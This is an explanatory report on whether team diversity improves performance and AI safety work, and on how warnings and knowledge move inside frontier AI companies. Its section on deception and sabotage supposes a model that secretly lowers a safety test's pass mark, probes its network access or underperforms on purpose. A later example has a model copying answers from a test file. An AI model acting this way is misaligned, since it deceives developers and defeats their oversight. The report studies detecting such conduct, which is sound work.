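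The testimony has similar weaknesses on the other side. Worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, and anonymous sources can't be checked. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. General alarm also differs from specific knowledge. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. An executive can take that estimate seriously and still not know what to do about the model due out next month, whereas a failed test gives her something to fix.

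Even so, it is hard to argue that these staff were silent or that their leaders had never heard the general case for caution. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for AI regulation, said that people had long avoided the subject in public for fear of seeming too alarmist. By the autumn, though, many were speaking openly, so incentives explain more than missing information does on the broad question of pace. The reporting doesn't settle whether a particular warning about a particular model reached the right person.

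### Telling the two views apart

Both views predict that a release will probably go ahead if a warning never reaches the person who can stop it. They disagree about what happens when the warning does reach that person. Distinguishing between them therefore requires records of a decision in which someone with the authority to delay received a specific warning beforehand and understood it. She might have shown that she understood by restating the warning in her own words, as the incoming doctor does in I-PASS.

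Suppose a company had 20 comparably serious warnings, and only ten reached executives. If it delayed the release in seven of those ten cases, but in only one of the ten where the warning never reached them, communication would be the main obstacle. If it delayed only two releases when executives received the warning and one when they didn't, executives would mostly be going ahead despite knowing about the warnings. It would also help to know whether they delayed less often when a rival was about to launch, since a rival's timetable doesn't affect how dangerous the model is.

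In practice, the warnings that reached executives would differ from those that didn't. Staff may push harder on the most serious ones. They may also stop raising concerns with an executive who never acts on them. In that case, incentives at the top would have caused the silence, but an investigator could easily mistake it for a communication problem.

A company could avoid some of these problems by changing one thing at a time. It might send evaluators' objections straight to the person who approves releases, without changing her targets or powers. If many more objections reached her but she delayed no more releases than before, the second view would look much stronger. Or it might give the evaluators power to stop a release without giving anyone new information. If they stopped releases over hazards that executives had already known about and accepted, authority would have been the obstacle.

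For either test, the company would have to record every warning, including those that turned out to be false alarms. If investigators open the files only after a disaster, they will find the warning that came true, and the disaster will look easy to predict.

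## Does diversity improve team performance?

Researchers who decide what to measure only after seeing how teams performed will almost always find some kind of diversity that seems to go with some measure of performance, if they have enough of each to choose from. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) is a registered report, which limited the researchers' freedom to choose in this way. They set out their hypotheses and methods, and a journal accepted the plan, before they began to collect data systematically.

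Registration matters a lot in a meta-analysis because the researchers have so many choices to make, such as whether to include student projects, how to handle a study that reports ten correlations, and how small an effect must be to count as negligible. Wallrich and colleagues settled the last question beforehand by calling any correlation between −0.1 and 0.1 insubstantial. They changed some details later. For example, their planned definition of task complexity proved too vague to apply consistently, so they classified tasks by how much education or expertise they required. They listed these changes, so readers can judge whether any of them biased the result.

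A meta-analysis of team diversity and performance used 2,638 correlations from 615 reports, found by searching in 13 languages. The largest earlier meta-analysis it lists had 612 correlations. Top management teams make up 43% of the data. Executives choosing a strategy do very different work from people training a model, so the results apply to frontier AI only by analogy.

Wallrich and colleagues sorted diversity into demographic (including gender and age), cognitive (including education, values and personality) and job-related (job function and length of service) groups. Knowledge diversity falls into the last two, because they counted degree subject as cognitive and job function as job-related.

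| Kind of diversity | Average correlation with performance | Range likely to contain 80% of the true correlations |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 0.024 | −0.167 to 0.215 |
| Demographic | 0.014 | −0.178 to 0.205 |
| Cognitive | 0.020 | −0.171 to 0.212 |
| Job-related | 0.042 | −0.150 to 0.233 |

All four averages are positive, statistically significant and clearly within the range that Wallrich and colleagues had called insubstantial. The demographic average is the least certain, because significant negative correlations for demographic diversity were published only about a third as often as expected. This suggests that some went unpublished and that the true average is slightly lower.

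Among the more specific differences, those in job function, degree subject, length of service, gender and nationality had small positive correlations with team performance. Differences in age, ethnicity, level of education and values had no reliable correlation.

### How much is a correlation of 0.05?

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variance in one measure that the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.05 therefore accounts for 0.25% of the variance in team performance (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025), and other factors, such as skill, money, leadership and luck, account for the rest.

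It may be easier to picture a bet. Someone picks two teams at random, and you bet that the more diverse one performs better. If diversity and performance follow bell curves and have a straight-line relationship, your chance of winning is:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If the correlation between diversity and performance were 0.05, the more diverse of two teams would perform better 51.6% of the time. At the overall average correlation of 0.024, it would do so 50.8% of the time. A company with hundreds of teams might welcome such a small advantage if it had no drawbacks. But a manager choosing four people to test a model can predict their performance much better from what she knows about the candidates than from how diverse the group would be.

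Diversity may not cause even this small advantage, because nearly all the correlations come from observing existing teams. Still, if diversity had a large effect in most workplaces, more than 2,600 correlations would probably not average so close to zero.

The true correlation varies a lot from case to case, as the ranges in the table's last column show. These ranges are much wider than the uncertainty about the average. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, about 30% of them are above 0.1 and about 20% are below −0.1. Roughly half would then be substantial by Wallrich and colleagues' standard, even though the average is not.

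### When diversity helps more

Wallrich and colleagues tried to find out which conditions, or moderators, separate the cases where diversity helps team performance from those where it hurts. None of the conditions they planned to test explained as much as 5% of the variation in the correlations between diversity and performance.

Cognitive and job-related diversity correlated more positively with performance when the work was complex, although the average correlations stayed below 0.1. When Wallrich and colleagues considered all their planned conditions together, complexity had only a marginal effect, and only for cognitive diversity. Cognitive diversity correlated less positively with performance in collectivist countries, where people put more weight on the group, and this result was more robust than the one for complexity.

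The most relevant comparison for frontier AI is between research and development teams and other teams, though it was not in the original plan. The average correlation between diversity and performance was 0.058 in research and development teams and 0.020 in other teams, and the difference came mainly from job-related diversity. Even the higher correlation explains only about a third of 1% of the variance in performance.

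How researchers measured performance also mattered. When people rated the teams, job-related diversity looked better and demographic diversity looked worse than they did on objective measures. On objective measures, the average correlation with performance was about 0.025 for each type of diversity. Raters may expect teams with a mix of professions to do well and teams with a mix of ages or ethnic groups to have trouble, and rate them accordingly.

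Studies that set out to test diversity also found larger correlations than studies that only recorded it along with other facts about the team. The difference remained when Wallrich and colleagues accounted for other conditions. Someone who reads only the papers about diversity will therefore overestimate how much it matters.

Wallrich and colleagues found that diversity did not help more when team members depended heavily on each other's work, although they had expected it to. The correlation between diversity and performance did not improve over the decades, and how long teams had existed made no consistent difference. The researchers couldn't test whether psychological safety helps diverse teams, because few studies reported it and those that did had looked only at teams where it was high.

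The effect of diversity seems to depend little on which teams are studied. Differences between one sample of teams and another accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the correlations. About 92% came from differences between individual correlations, including those that researchers had calculated for the same teams. A team might, for example, become more creative because of its mix of professions but slower because of its mix of ages, so a company would need to consider which kind of diversity it means and which result it wants.

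### Do opposing effects cancel out?

Wallrich and colleagues suspect that the average effect is so small because wider knowledge helps teams while conflicting identities harm them, which fits the categorization-elaboration model. Suppose diversity increases information elaboration with a strength of 0.3, and elaboration improves performance with a strength of 0.4. This path contributes 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If diversity also splits the team into camps with a strength of 0.3, and the split affects performance with a strength of −0.4, the second path contributes −0.12. The total effect is then zero, even though diversity has two sizeable effects.

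Reineke, Steinmetz and Isidor, in *Diversity, Team Mechanisms, and Performance*, tested this explanation on data from 218 studies. They covered six kinds of diversity: gender, age, ethnicity, function, education and experience. For each, they estimated both paths at once, one through how much members elaborated information and the other through whether they split into camps. The only significant link they found between diversity and either mechanism was a weak negative one between ethnic diversity and elaboration, the opposite of what they had predicted.

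This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that two large effects usually cancel out. It is weaker evidence against the full model, which says that diversity leads to elaboration only under the right conditions. Reineke and colleagues looked for such conditions in the type of team and how long its members had worked together, but found none. However, their search terms for elaboration also included communication and cooperation. A team can have plenty of both without combining what its members know, so the test may have missed some of the elaboration the model describes.

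### A field experiment with 218 teams

In *The Grammar of Diverse Knowledge Combination in Teams*, Boudreau and Kaushik (2024) got around the problem of how teams form by randomly assigning 872 students and graduates of an American university to teams of four. The participants were 30 years old on average and came from eight fields, including business, engineering, law and nursing. Over three weeks, each team worked online to design a game that combined digital play with physical objects or places. The teams had to explain how people would use the game, sketch the technology and make a business case.

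Twelve executives scored each proposal out of ten for quality and novelty, without knowing which team it came from. Teams with an intermediate mix of fields scored about one point higher on quality than single-field or extremely mixed teams. They also scored highest on novelty, but among proposals of equal quality, those from more mixed teams tended to be more novel.

Boudreau and Kaushik measured the mix with the Blau index. To calculate it, you square each field's share of the team, add up the squares and subtract the total from 1. A team of four can have only five values:

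| Members by field | Blau index |
|---|---|
| All four from one field | 0 |
| Three and one | 0.375 |
| Two and two | 0.5 |
| Two, one and one | 0.625 |
| Four different fields | 0.75 |

The best teams had two members from each of two fields relevant to the problem. The relevant fields were business, computer science, design and engineering. Two engineers and two designers would have an advantage over two lawyers and two nurses, though both teams are equally diverse by the Blau index (0.5 for both). Having just one person from a relevant field made no detectable difference.

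Boudreau and Kaushik's full model explained almost 25% of the variation in the results. Subgroups of people from the same field accounted for 54% of the explained variation, far more than the team's overall diversity, which accounted for about 6%, or roughly 1.5% of all the variation.

This result is evidence against the view that faultlines are always bad, because a two-and-two team divides evenly into two subgroups. Boudreau and Kaushik think the pairs helped teams make sense of the task quickly and build momentum. Some of the advantage may also have come from being more likely to finish, since any team that failed to submit a complete proposal got zero. Most participants were presumably fitting the project around jobs or courses, and two people from the same field could cover for each other if one got busy.

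If Boudreau and Kaushik's result carries over to frontier AI, a company testing a model's knowledge of biology should choose two biologists and two engineers over one biologist and three engineers. The hidden-profile experiment by Stasser and Titus also suggested that a lone objector may need an ally. But one virologist may be enough to spot a dangerous answer, whereas writing a game proposal takes sustained work from several people. Boudreau and Kaushik tried many ways of describing each team's mix, so someone should replicate their result before companies rely on it.

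### Diversity within and between teams

A company can have varied knowledge without mixing it inside every team. For example, a firm with two chemists and two geneticists could put the chemists in one team and the geneticists in another. It could also put one chemist and one geneticist in each team, which would make the two teams alike but give each team varied knowledge.

*Organizing Knowledge Production Within a Firm* compares these arrangements in 476 venture-backed American biotechnology firms founded between 1980 and 2000. It treats the inventors named on a patent as a team and uses their earlier patents to measure what they knew. Its main outcome is how often other patents cited the firm's inventions within four years of application.

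Both kinds of diversity range from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete difference). An increase from 0 to 1 in diversity between teams was associated with 63% to 90% more citations, depending on which other factors the analysis controlled for. The same increase within teams was associated with about 50% to 57% fewer. Few firms would ever change that much. For a more realistic increase of 0.2, the same model implies about 10% more citations for diversity between teams (using the 63% figure) and about 16% fewer for diversity within them (using the 57% figure).

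The disadvantage of diversity within teams seemed to disappear when firms combined technologies that people had rarely combined before, though the evidence for this is weaker. This makes sense because a team joining two methods for the first time probably needs both a geneticist and a chemist, while one making a slight improvement to a known method may not.

Close ties between teammates may also have a drawback. In the data, firms gained less from differences between teams when teammates had a lot of experience inventing together, perhaps because such teammates consult other teams less often.

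These comparisons follow the same firms over time, so they don't just reflect some firms always being better than others. But a new research director could still have reorganised the teams and improved the science in the same year. Patents also cover only the projects that led to an invention, so patent citations wouldn't show, for example, whether mixed teams abandoned bad ideas sooner.

The biotechnology firms seem to have done best with specialised teams, while Boudreau and Kaushik's best teams each combined two fields. These results are compatible, because in both cases specialists did well when they had a colleague from their own field. A frontier AI company might keep its biologists together and make it easy for engineers to consult them. However, the young biotechnology firms probably had most of their teams close together, so a company that restricts contact between teams might not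 get the same benefit from specialisation.

### Diversity, conflict and psychological safety in software teams

Most software teams don't build anything like a frontier model, but they resemble frontier AI teams more than boards or biotechnology laboratories do. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Diversity*, Verwijs and Russo (2023) surveyed 1,118 members of 161 software teams through an online tool that teams use to assess how they work. They measured effectiveness by asking members about their team's morale and the satisfaction of stakeholders such as customers and users.

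Verwijs and Russo studied diversity in age, gender, role and cultural background. Only age diversity was associated with greater effectiveness, and only gender diversity with more personal conflict. Members of psychologically safe teams reported greater effectiveness and less conflict. But psychological safety didn't change the relationship between diversity and effectiveness, so it seems to have helped uniform teams about as much as diverse ones.

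The benefits of psychological safety are probably smaller than they look here, because the same people rated both safety and effectiveness. Someone who enjoys working in a team may give it high marks for everything. Verwijs and Russo adjusted for people's tendency to give socially desirable answers, but this wouldn't remove the effect of honest enthusiasm.

The survey was also too small to detect effects as small as those Wallrich and colleagues found. In a simple comparison of 161 teams, a correlation has to reach about 0.155 to be statistically significant, nearly four times the pooled average of 0.042 for job-related diversity. A study would need about 4,450 teams for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. Verwijs and Russo therefore can't rule out a small benefit from mixing roles. Most of their teams had no cultural diversity, so they had even less chance of detecting its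 effects.

Verwijs and Russo's age result needs confirmation. They tested four kinds of diversity against two outcomes, and eight independent tests have about a one in three chance of producing at least one false positive. Wallrich and colleagues had far more data and found no reliable link between age diversity and performance.

The gender result is hard to apply to balanced teams because only about 14% of respondents worked in teams with roughly equal numbers of men and women. More than two-thirds worked in teams that were about 80% male. In Boudreau and Kaushik's experiment, gender-balanced teams did better than teams dominated by either men or women. Conflict might therefore depend on whether a team has one woman or several, but a one-time survey can't show what caused the conflict.

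### What the averages leave out

Diversity's average effect on team performance can be near zero even when it helps a lot on some tasks and hurts a lot on others. If diverse teams did 10% better than uniform ones at designing new safety tests and 10% worse at restarting a crashed training run, the average difference would be zero in a company with equal numbers of both jobs. A manager who relied on that average would miss the chance to assign each job to the type of team that does it better.

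This could well be happening, but nobody has yet shown which jobs diversity helps and which it harms. Wallrich and colleagues found stronger correlations between diversity and team performance in research and creative work, though the correlations for other work were also slightly positive. Their results show that diversity probably helps a little more in some kinds of work, but they don't show that it reliably harms the rest.

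An ordinary correlation also misses benefits that rise and then fall. If teams score 5 with no diversity, 6 with half the maximum and 5 with the maximum, and there are equal numbers of each, the correlation is zero even though the middle group scores a point higher. Boudreau and Kaushik found roughly this pattern. Of the 534 English-language reports that Wallrich and colleagues used, only 33 tested for a curve, and only one properly checked whether the benefit turned into a loss.

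None of these studies measures rare, severe failures. The executives in Boudreau and Kaushik's experiment judged proposals for games that no one had built. The biotechnology data are citation counts, and the software survey covers morale and satisfaction. Wallrich and colleagues pooled measures such as productivity, creativity and financial results.

A small correlation can also reflect a large difference in risk when the outcome is a rare disaster. Suppose that half of all teams are diverse and have a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, while the rest have a 2% chance. The diverse teams would have half the risk, but the correlation between diversity and accidents would be only about −0.04, which explains less than 0.2% of the variance. By the standard that Wallrich and colleagues used for ordinary performance, a correlation that small would count as insubstantial.

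The pooled correlation of 0.042 for job-related diversity describes outcomes other than accidents, so it doesn't show a similar reduction in accidents. Varied teams could be slightly more productive and have either more or fewer accidents. A team might raise its productivity by skipping safety checks, and a study that measured only output would count this as an improvement.

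## Do diverse teams build fairer or safer AI systems?

Researchers who study AI engineers can test the finished model for harm as well as for performance. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) did this in *Biased Programmers?* to find out whether biased predictions come mainly from the people who write the software or from the data they train it on. They gave about 400 machine-learning engineers the same task of predicting people's maths scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application.

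Each engineer built a model and applied it to 20,000 people who weren't in the training data, producing 8.2 million predictions in all. Cowgill and colleagues could compare every prediction with the person's actual score, which came from an OECD survey of adult skills. They also gave the models pairs of applications that were identical except for the applicant's gender, to see how much the prediction changed.

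About 80% of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the job was a graded assignment. They had 1.2 years of work experience on average. The others were freelancers with nearly four years. Cowgill and colleagues assigned everyone at random to one of four groups:

| Group | Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrepresentative | None |
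| 2 | Representative | None |
| 3 | Unrepresentative | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| 4 | Unrepresentative | The reminder and a short guide to correcting the data |

Within each group, they also randomly varied the incentives for making good predictions.

### What the engineers' backgrounds changed

The training data mattered most. Engineers with representative data built less biased models, and about a third of the benefit came from their behaviour, because they worked longer and responded more strongly to incentives. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and their models were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

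Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code. They also found none for engineers who showed little bias on a test of how strongly people associate gender with careers. The result is firmer for women, who made up 29% of the engineers, than for minorities. Only about 5% of the engineers, or roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, and they were spread over four groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference for them.

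But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, especially engineers of the same gender. Two men's errors were more likely to be correlated than a man's and a woman's, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy more than averaging two men's. Cowgill and colleagues' four-page summary doesn't give the correlations or the size of the improvement.

This is better evidence for the accuracy of mixed teams than for their fairness. Suppose changing an applicant from a man to a woman lowers one model's prediction by 10 points and another's by 6. Their average prediction then falls by 8. Averaging removes this kind of bias only if the models are biased in opposite directions. Cowgill and colleagues also found no sign that women's models were less biased than men's.

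Press coverage blurred the distinction between individual bias and shared mistakes. VentureBeat ran the headline *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, but acknowledged in the article that individuals were about equally biased, whatever their race or gender. The men's weakness was that they duplicated each other's mistakes.

The engineers in this experiment also worked separately, and the researchers formed "teams" only by averaging their predictions afterwards. Real colleagues might have copied each other's methods, making their errors more alike, or argued and found a better method than any of them had alone.

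The experiment began in May 2019, according to its public registration (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), and its models were far simpler than a modern language model. A frontier AI team doesn't build two models separately and average them, so the finding about correlated errors is most relevant when people make separate estimates, such as forecasts of a model's failure rate. Researchers could study model building itself by repeating the experiment with engineers who each fine-tune a copy of the same language model.

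### What developers say about diversity

*The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) reports the views of 25 professionals at a large software company in Brazil and Portugal, collected mostly through interviews. They had worked together, so they could describe how colleagues influence each other, which studies of engineers working alone can't show. They came from four AI projects: a sign-language translator, predictive models for an oil and gas company, an educational use of language models, and facial recognition for a cosmetics company. None of the four teams was building frontier AI, though the education project used the same general kind of model.

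The researchers sorted the answers into six roles for diversity:

- It brought in perspectives that helped the team to notice bias.
- It gave developers more empathy for users unlike themselves.
- It drew attention to systemic discrimination.
- It made decisions more inclusive.
- It combined kinds of expertise that a complicated bias problem might require.
- It acted as a safeguard against bias throughout the project.

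These overlap a good deal. For example, a colleague who notices that a dataset leaves out dark-skinned people could fit at least three of them.

The clearest case is the sign-language project, where having a deaf colleague led the team to rethink how people would interact with the product and to treat accessibility as a basic design question instead of a side issue. One participant said that having someone from the deaf community "completely changed the way we worked". Another said that without deaf people involved, the team would have spent a lot of effort and money trying to understand the problem.

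This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the translator improved. De Souza Santos and colleagues didn't measure how well it served deaf users or compare it with one built by an all-hearing team. Such a team might have learned the same things by testing prototypes with deaf users or hiring a deaf consultant. The interviewees could describe how their work had changed, but they couldn't know what a different team would have built or report biases that everyone on the project had missed.

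Participants also had reasons to be positive. The interviews weren't anonymous, and they were about reducing bias, which few professionals would criticize. Nobody described any conflict arising from diversity, although Verwijs and Russo's survey of software teams had linked gender diversity to more conflict. De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have given socially acceptable answers. The paper also reports a puzzling total of 4 hours and 49 minutes of recordings, which is enough for only 12 interviews at the stated minimum of 23 minutes each.

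Individual background made no difference to bias in Cowgill's experiment, but the engineers had to use the data they were given, so this result may be consistent with the interviews. One participant at the Brazilian company described a team that revised its dataset to include people with vitiligo, which causes pale patches of skin, because standard models had failed to represent them. If mixed teams are more likely to make changes like this, diversity could reduce bias by improving the training data, which mattered most in the experiment. Researchers could test this by giving mixed and uniform teams the same flawed dataset, letting them collect more data, and measuring the bias of the models they built.

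### Who judges what is harmful?

Companies often hire outsiders to rate a model's answers. These raters may never meet the engineers, but their ratings can influence how the company trains the model and whether it considers the model safe. Three studies led by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind examined how raters' backgrounds affect their judgments. These studies are fairly close to direct evidence from a frontier AI company, although they mostly concern recruited participants rather than permanent staff.

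In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke an early chatbot into saying something unsafe. After the researchers dropped 19 raters for careless work, the majority verdict of the other 104 differed from that of in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations. The experts alone judged 30% of all the conversations unsafe, and the majority of raters alone judged another 4% unsafe.

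The experts also defined the rating guidelines, so they may have flagged violations that ordinary users didn't mind. Their ratings therefore don't establish that experts catch more harm than a diverse crowd. A company can also lose most of the benefit of a diverse group of raters by taking a majority vote, which hides a lot of what the group knows. If all 23 Black raters had found a conversation unsafe and everyone else had found it safe, the verdict would have been safe by 81 votes to 23.

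In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave more weight to the people a harmful answer was about. In January 2024, 225 people red-teamed a company's model, deliberately trying to make it misbehave, over 8,360 conversations. Some had instructions to make it insult or stereotype a particular demographic group. Other participants, some from the targeted group and some not, then judged whether the model had broken the rules.

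Members of the targeted group found a violation in 50% of the hate-speech conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. For the two rules combined, the paper gives 45% for members of the targeted group but two different figures for outsiders, 30% and 39%. Each conversation tested only one rule, and outsiders scored 41% on each, so their combined figure should also be about 41%. The separate figures are therefore safer to use, and the combined gap is probably smaller than the 15 points in the paper's text.

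Group members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, such as praising an ethnic group for being good at maths. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's hateful statement. When two raters disagreed strongly, a third read both their explanations before giving a judgment. This is slower than counting votes, but it gives a minority view a better chance of being considered.

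Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, extended this research to AI-generated images. They recruited 637 raters from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to judge 1,000 images along with the prompts that produced them. To simulate the small panels that companies typically use, they drew five ratings of each image from one demographic group and five from everyone else, then checked whether only one of the two panels would flag the image. They repeated this 100 times and kept the results that appeared in at least half of the draws.

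In a set of 450 images chosen to test for bias, separate panels of South Asian, Latino and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 images (about 5% or 6%) that the panel of everyone else passed. A panel of White raters missed 17 that the others flagged. Age made little difference to judgments of sexual or violent images, though the youngest raters flagged more bias.

The differences between groups were modest. A randomly chosen Black rater had about a 57% chance of giving a higher harm score than a randomly chosen White rater, where 50% would mean no difference. For women compared with men, the chance was 55%. Rastogi and colleagues chose the images because earlier raters had disagreed about them, so groups would probably differ less on a more typical set.

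This choice of images was also bound to make the raters trained in safety policy look lenient, because Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to images that the original submitter had called unsafe and most policy raters had called safe. That affects the study's finding that policy raters missed many of the biased images that the diverse raters considered harmful, which is apparently the reverse of the result for Google's experts in 2023. The researchers also didn't know the policy raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't separate the effect of training from that of age, gender or ethnicity.

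Rastogi and colleagues asked a small open language model to imitate different groups of raters, which a company might do to save money. The model's scores had an average correlation of only about 0.23 with those of the people it was imitating. A larger, newer model might do better, but a company would still have to check its scores against real people's.

### Who finds the harm in the first place?

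Getting a model to produce a harmful answer is a different skill from recognising one. Weidinger and colleagues tested this skill by assigning half the attacks targeting each demographic group to members of that group and half to outsiders, and found no significant difference in success.

However, their red-teamers had unusually detailed instructions that specified which rule to break, which group to target, how aggressive to be and what kind of user to imitate. Such detail could make up for some of the knowledge an outsider lacks. Personal background may matter more when testers have to decide for themselves what to look for.

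In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied a common assumption in South Korea that students and graduates of universities outside the Seoul area are less capable. Twenty people who had faced discrimination because of this stereotype red-teamed chatbots, using their experience to work out how to expose the models' bias. An American company could recruit testers of every age, gender and ethnicity on its list and still have nobody who knew about this stereotype.

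All 20 participants belonged to the stereotyped group, so the study can't show that outsiders would have found less. Participants found the work stressful and had negative thoughts about their group's identity, though they also felt empowered by helping to protect others. The researchers had already screened out seven applicants with symptoms that put them at risk of being traumatised again. A company that asks its employees to do this work may not screen them as carefully.

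Companies may also get this work for free. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organisations, cites earlier research which found that responsible-AI work often falls to marginalised staff, who volunteer for it and rarely advance their careers by doing it. If a company relies on one employee to notice when its model is racist, it has no check once she leaves or tires of the work.

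Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which medical professionals found serious clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on AI evaluation, simply states that red-teaming requires diverse backgrounds and domain expertise. This may be right, but many testers seem to have little training outside their technical field. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that most employees who test models have limited proficiency in languages, culture, history, law or ethics. Frontier companies may do better, since some employ biologists and lawyers. Gaps can also come from how people think about the task. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that a framing inherited from red-teaming's adversarial origins often leads people to neglect harms such as racial stereotypes and the marginalisation of dialects, in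 favour of risks that are easy to measure or already controversial.

Comparing testers fairly is hard because their instructions also affect what they find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran simulations that varied only the instructions and kept the attacker, the model and the type of risk the same. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both worked better than descriptions in between. The researchers found the same patterns with a frontier model as both attacker and target, though human testers may respond differently.

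Suppose a company gives its biologists a brief full of examples and its engineers a page of definitions. If the biologists then find more problems, the difference in instructions could be the whole explanation.

Results also depend on how a company counts successful attacks. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight methods of judging harmfulness on identical model outputs. The choice of method and cutoff changed the measured success rate and, in one comparison, which of two models looked more robust. This is a particular problem for studies of testers' backgrounds. If a tester gets a model to produce a subtle insult about her own group, and only outsiders judge the result, they may record her attack as a failure.

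### Deception, sabotage and loss of control

Personal background is directly relevant to judging offensive content, because the harm depends partly on how the people concerned understand it. Deception and sabotage don't depend on people's views in this way. If a company asks a model to repair a safety test, for example, and the model secretly lowers the pass mark so that a dangerous system will pass, that is sabotage. A reviewer is most likely to catch it if she can read the code and knows what the pass mark should have been.

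Professional expertise therefore probably matters more here than demographic background. A security engineer might recognise that a model is testing the limits of its network access, and a biologist might notice that it is deliberately getting easy questions wrong. But this is mostly an inference from what the work involves. The DICES, STAR and image studies looked at harmful or offensive content, and Kim and colleagues looked at stereotypes, so their results don't show what kind of team would catch a model that was deceiving its developers.

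Languages matter for both kinds of harm, so the distinction isn't perfectly clean. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* says that most testing is still limited to English. If a model hides its intentions only when it works in Korean, a company will need someone who reads Korean and knows what deception by a model looks like.

Experts can also share blind spots. Security engineers might all search the network logs but trust the model's own summary of what it did, while an alignment researcher would be more likely to doubt that summary. The useful kind of diversity in this case is knowledge diversity.

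A frontier company could test this with a fairly small experiment. It could plant 20 acts of sabotage in 200 records of a model's work, then give the same records to a group of security engineers and a group of alignment researchers, with the same instructions and amount of time. If each group found 12, the two together could have found anywhere from 12 to 20. A total near 20 would be a good reason to use both kinds of expert, if they didn't also raise too many false alarms. However, the company could plant only the kinds of sabotage that its staff had already thought of, and real sabotage by a model might take other forms.

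## How knowledge moves inside AI companies

If a security engineer and an alignment researcher each notice a different part of a problem, their company needs a way to combine what they know. It will mostly rely on ordinary channels such as chat, code review and written reports. Some of these are much better than others for sharing a vague suspicion, which may be all that anyone has early on.

### Following one odd result

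Suppose that a model's score on a set of coding problems rises from 61% to 74% overnight during reinforcement learning. The day before, an infrastructure engineer changed the permissions in the model's test environment, and the model can now open the file that holds the correct answers. It may have become better at coding, or it may be copying the answers. Companies publish little about how well their channels for sharing knowledge work, so what this example illustrates is based mostly on reasoning rather than measurement.

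The jump to 74% appears first in the experiment log, a record of each run's settings, data and scores. The log is precise, and anyone with access can search it months later. But it won't include the suspicion of the engineer watching the run that 74% looked too good, unless she adds a note. And if the log doesn't record the test environment's permissions, a reader can't use it to trace the jump to its cause.

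The permissions change went through code review, in which a second person reads a proposed change before it enters the shared codebase. Afterwards, two people know the new code in detail, and the reviewer has had a chance to ask why the author wanted it. The reviewer checked that the change did what its author intended, which it did, but a reviewer who understands file permissions may know nothing about that week's training runs.

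The engineer watching the run posts the curve in a chat channel and says it looks weird. This takes her ten seconds, so she can share a doubt she would never put in a report. The infrastructure engineer might see her message and make the connection at once. But he might be asleep or have no access to the channel, and by morning there could be two hundred newer messages below hers.

Two weeks later, someone writes a report on the run. Reports reach people who weren't there, and writing one forces the author to decide what she believes. She may also leave out whatever she can't yet support, so the 74% appears in a table without any mention of the doubt about it.

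Staff rotation could have helped. If the engineer had spent a month with the infrastructure group, she might have guessed the cause herself or known whom to ask. But her own group would have had to manage without her that month, and what people learn on a short visit goes out of date.

The company could also place a safety specialist in the post-training group. She would hear the remark about the weird curve, and she might know that a sudden jump on one test, with no change on similar ones, can be a sign of cheating. Over time, though, she could pick up the group's assumptions and lose touch with other safety staff. Specialists in the biotechnology and game-design studies did well when they had a colleague from their own field, which is a reason to place two together. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has moved safety work deeper into model development and now requires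 stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but it doesn't say whether any safety staff joined other teams.

If nobody makes the connection and the model ships, customers will find it worse at coding than its scores suggested, and the company will probably hold a review. Reviewers can then compare the log, the code change and the chat message, which nobody had a reason to do before. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI even let outsiders do this kind of work. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises (METR, 2026). OpenAI conceded in its own review that, in hindsight, some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner (Fortune, 2026).

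Reviews come late, though, and cover only the failures that someone noticed. The message about the weird curve will also stand out much more than it did when it was sent, because everyone now knows which of that month's weird curves mattered.

### Working at OpenAI and Anthropic

Calvin French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) describes a company that communicated almost entirely through Slack. French-Owen, a software engineer who had founded a company, joined OpenAI in May 2024 and left about a year later. He thinks he received about ten emails in that time. Executives regularly joined in on Slack, so a message could reach the top quickly. But the company had several Slack workspaces with different permissions, and he found Slack workable only for people who chose their channels carefully.

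Gizmodo concluded from this that critical decisions and technical documentation were kept in fleeting chat threads, where someone who missed a message might miss a product launch. French-Owen made the milder claim that Slack is distracting for disorganised people, and he didn't describe any serious failure it had caused.

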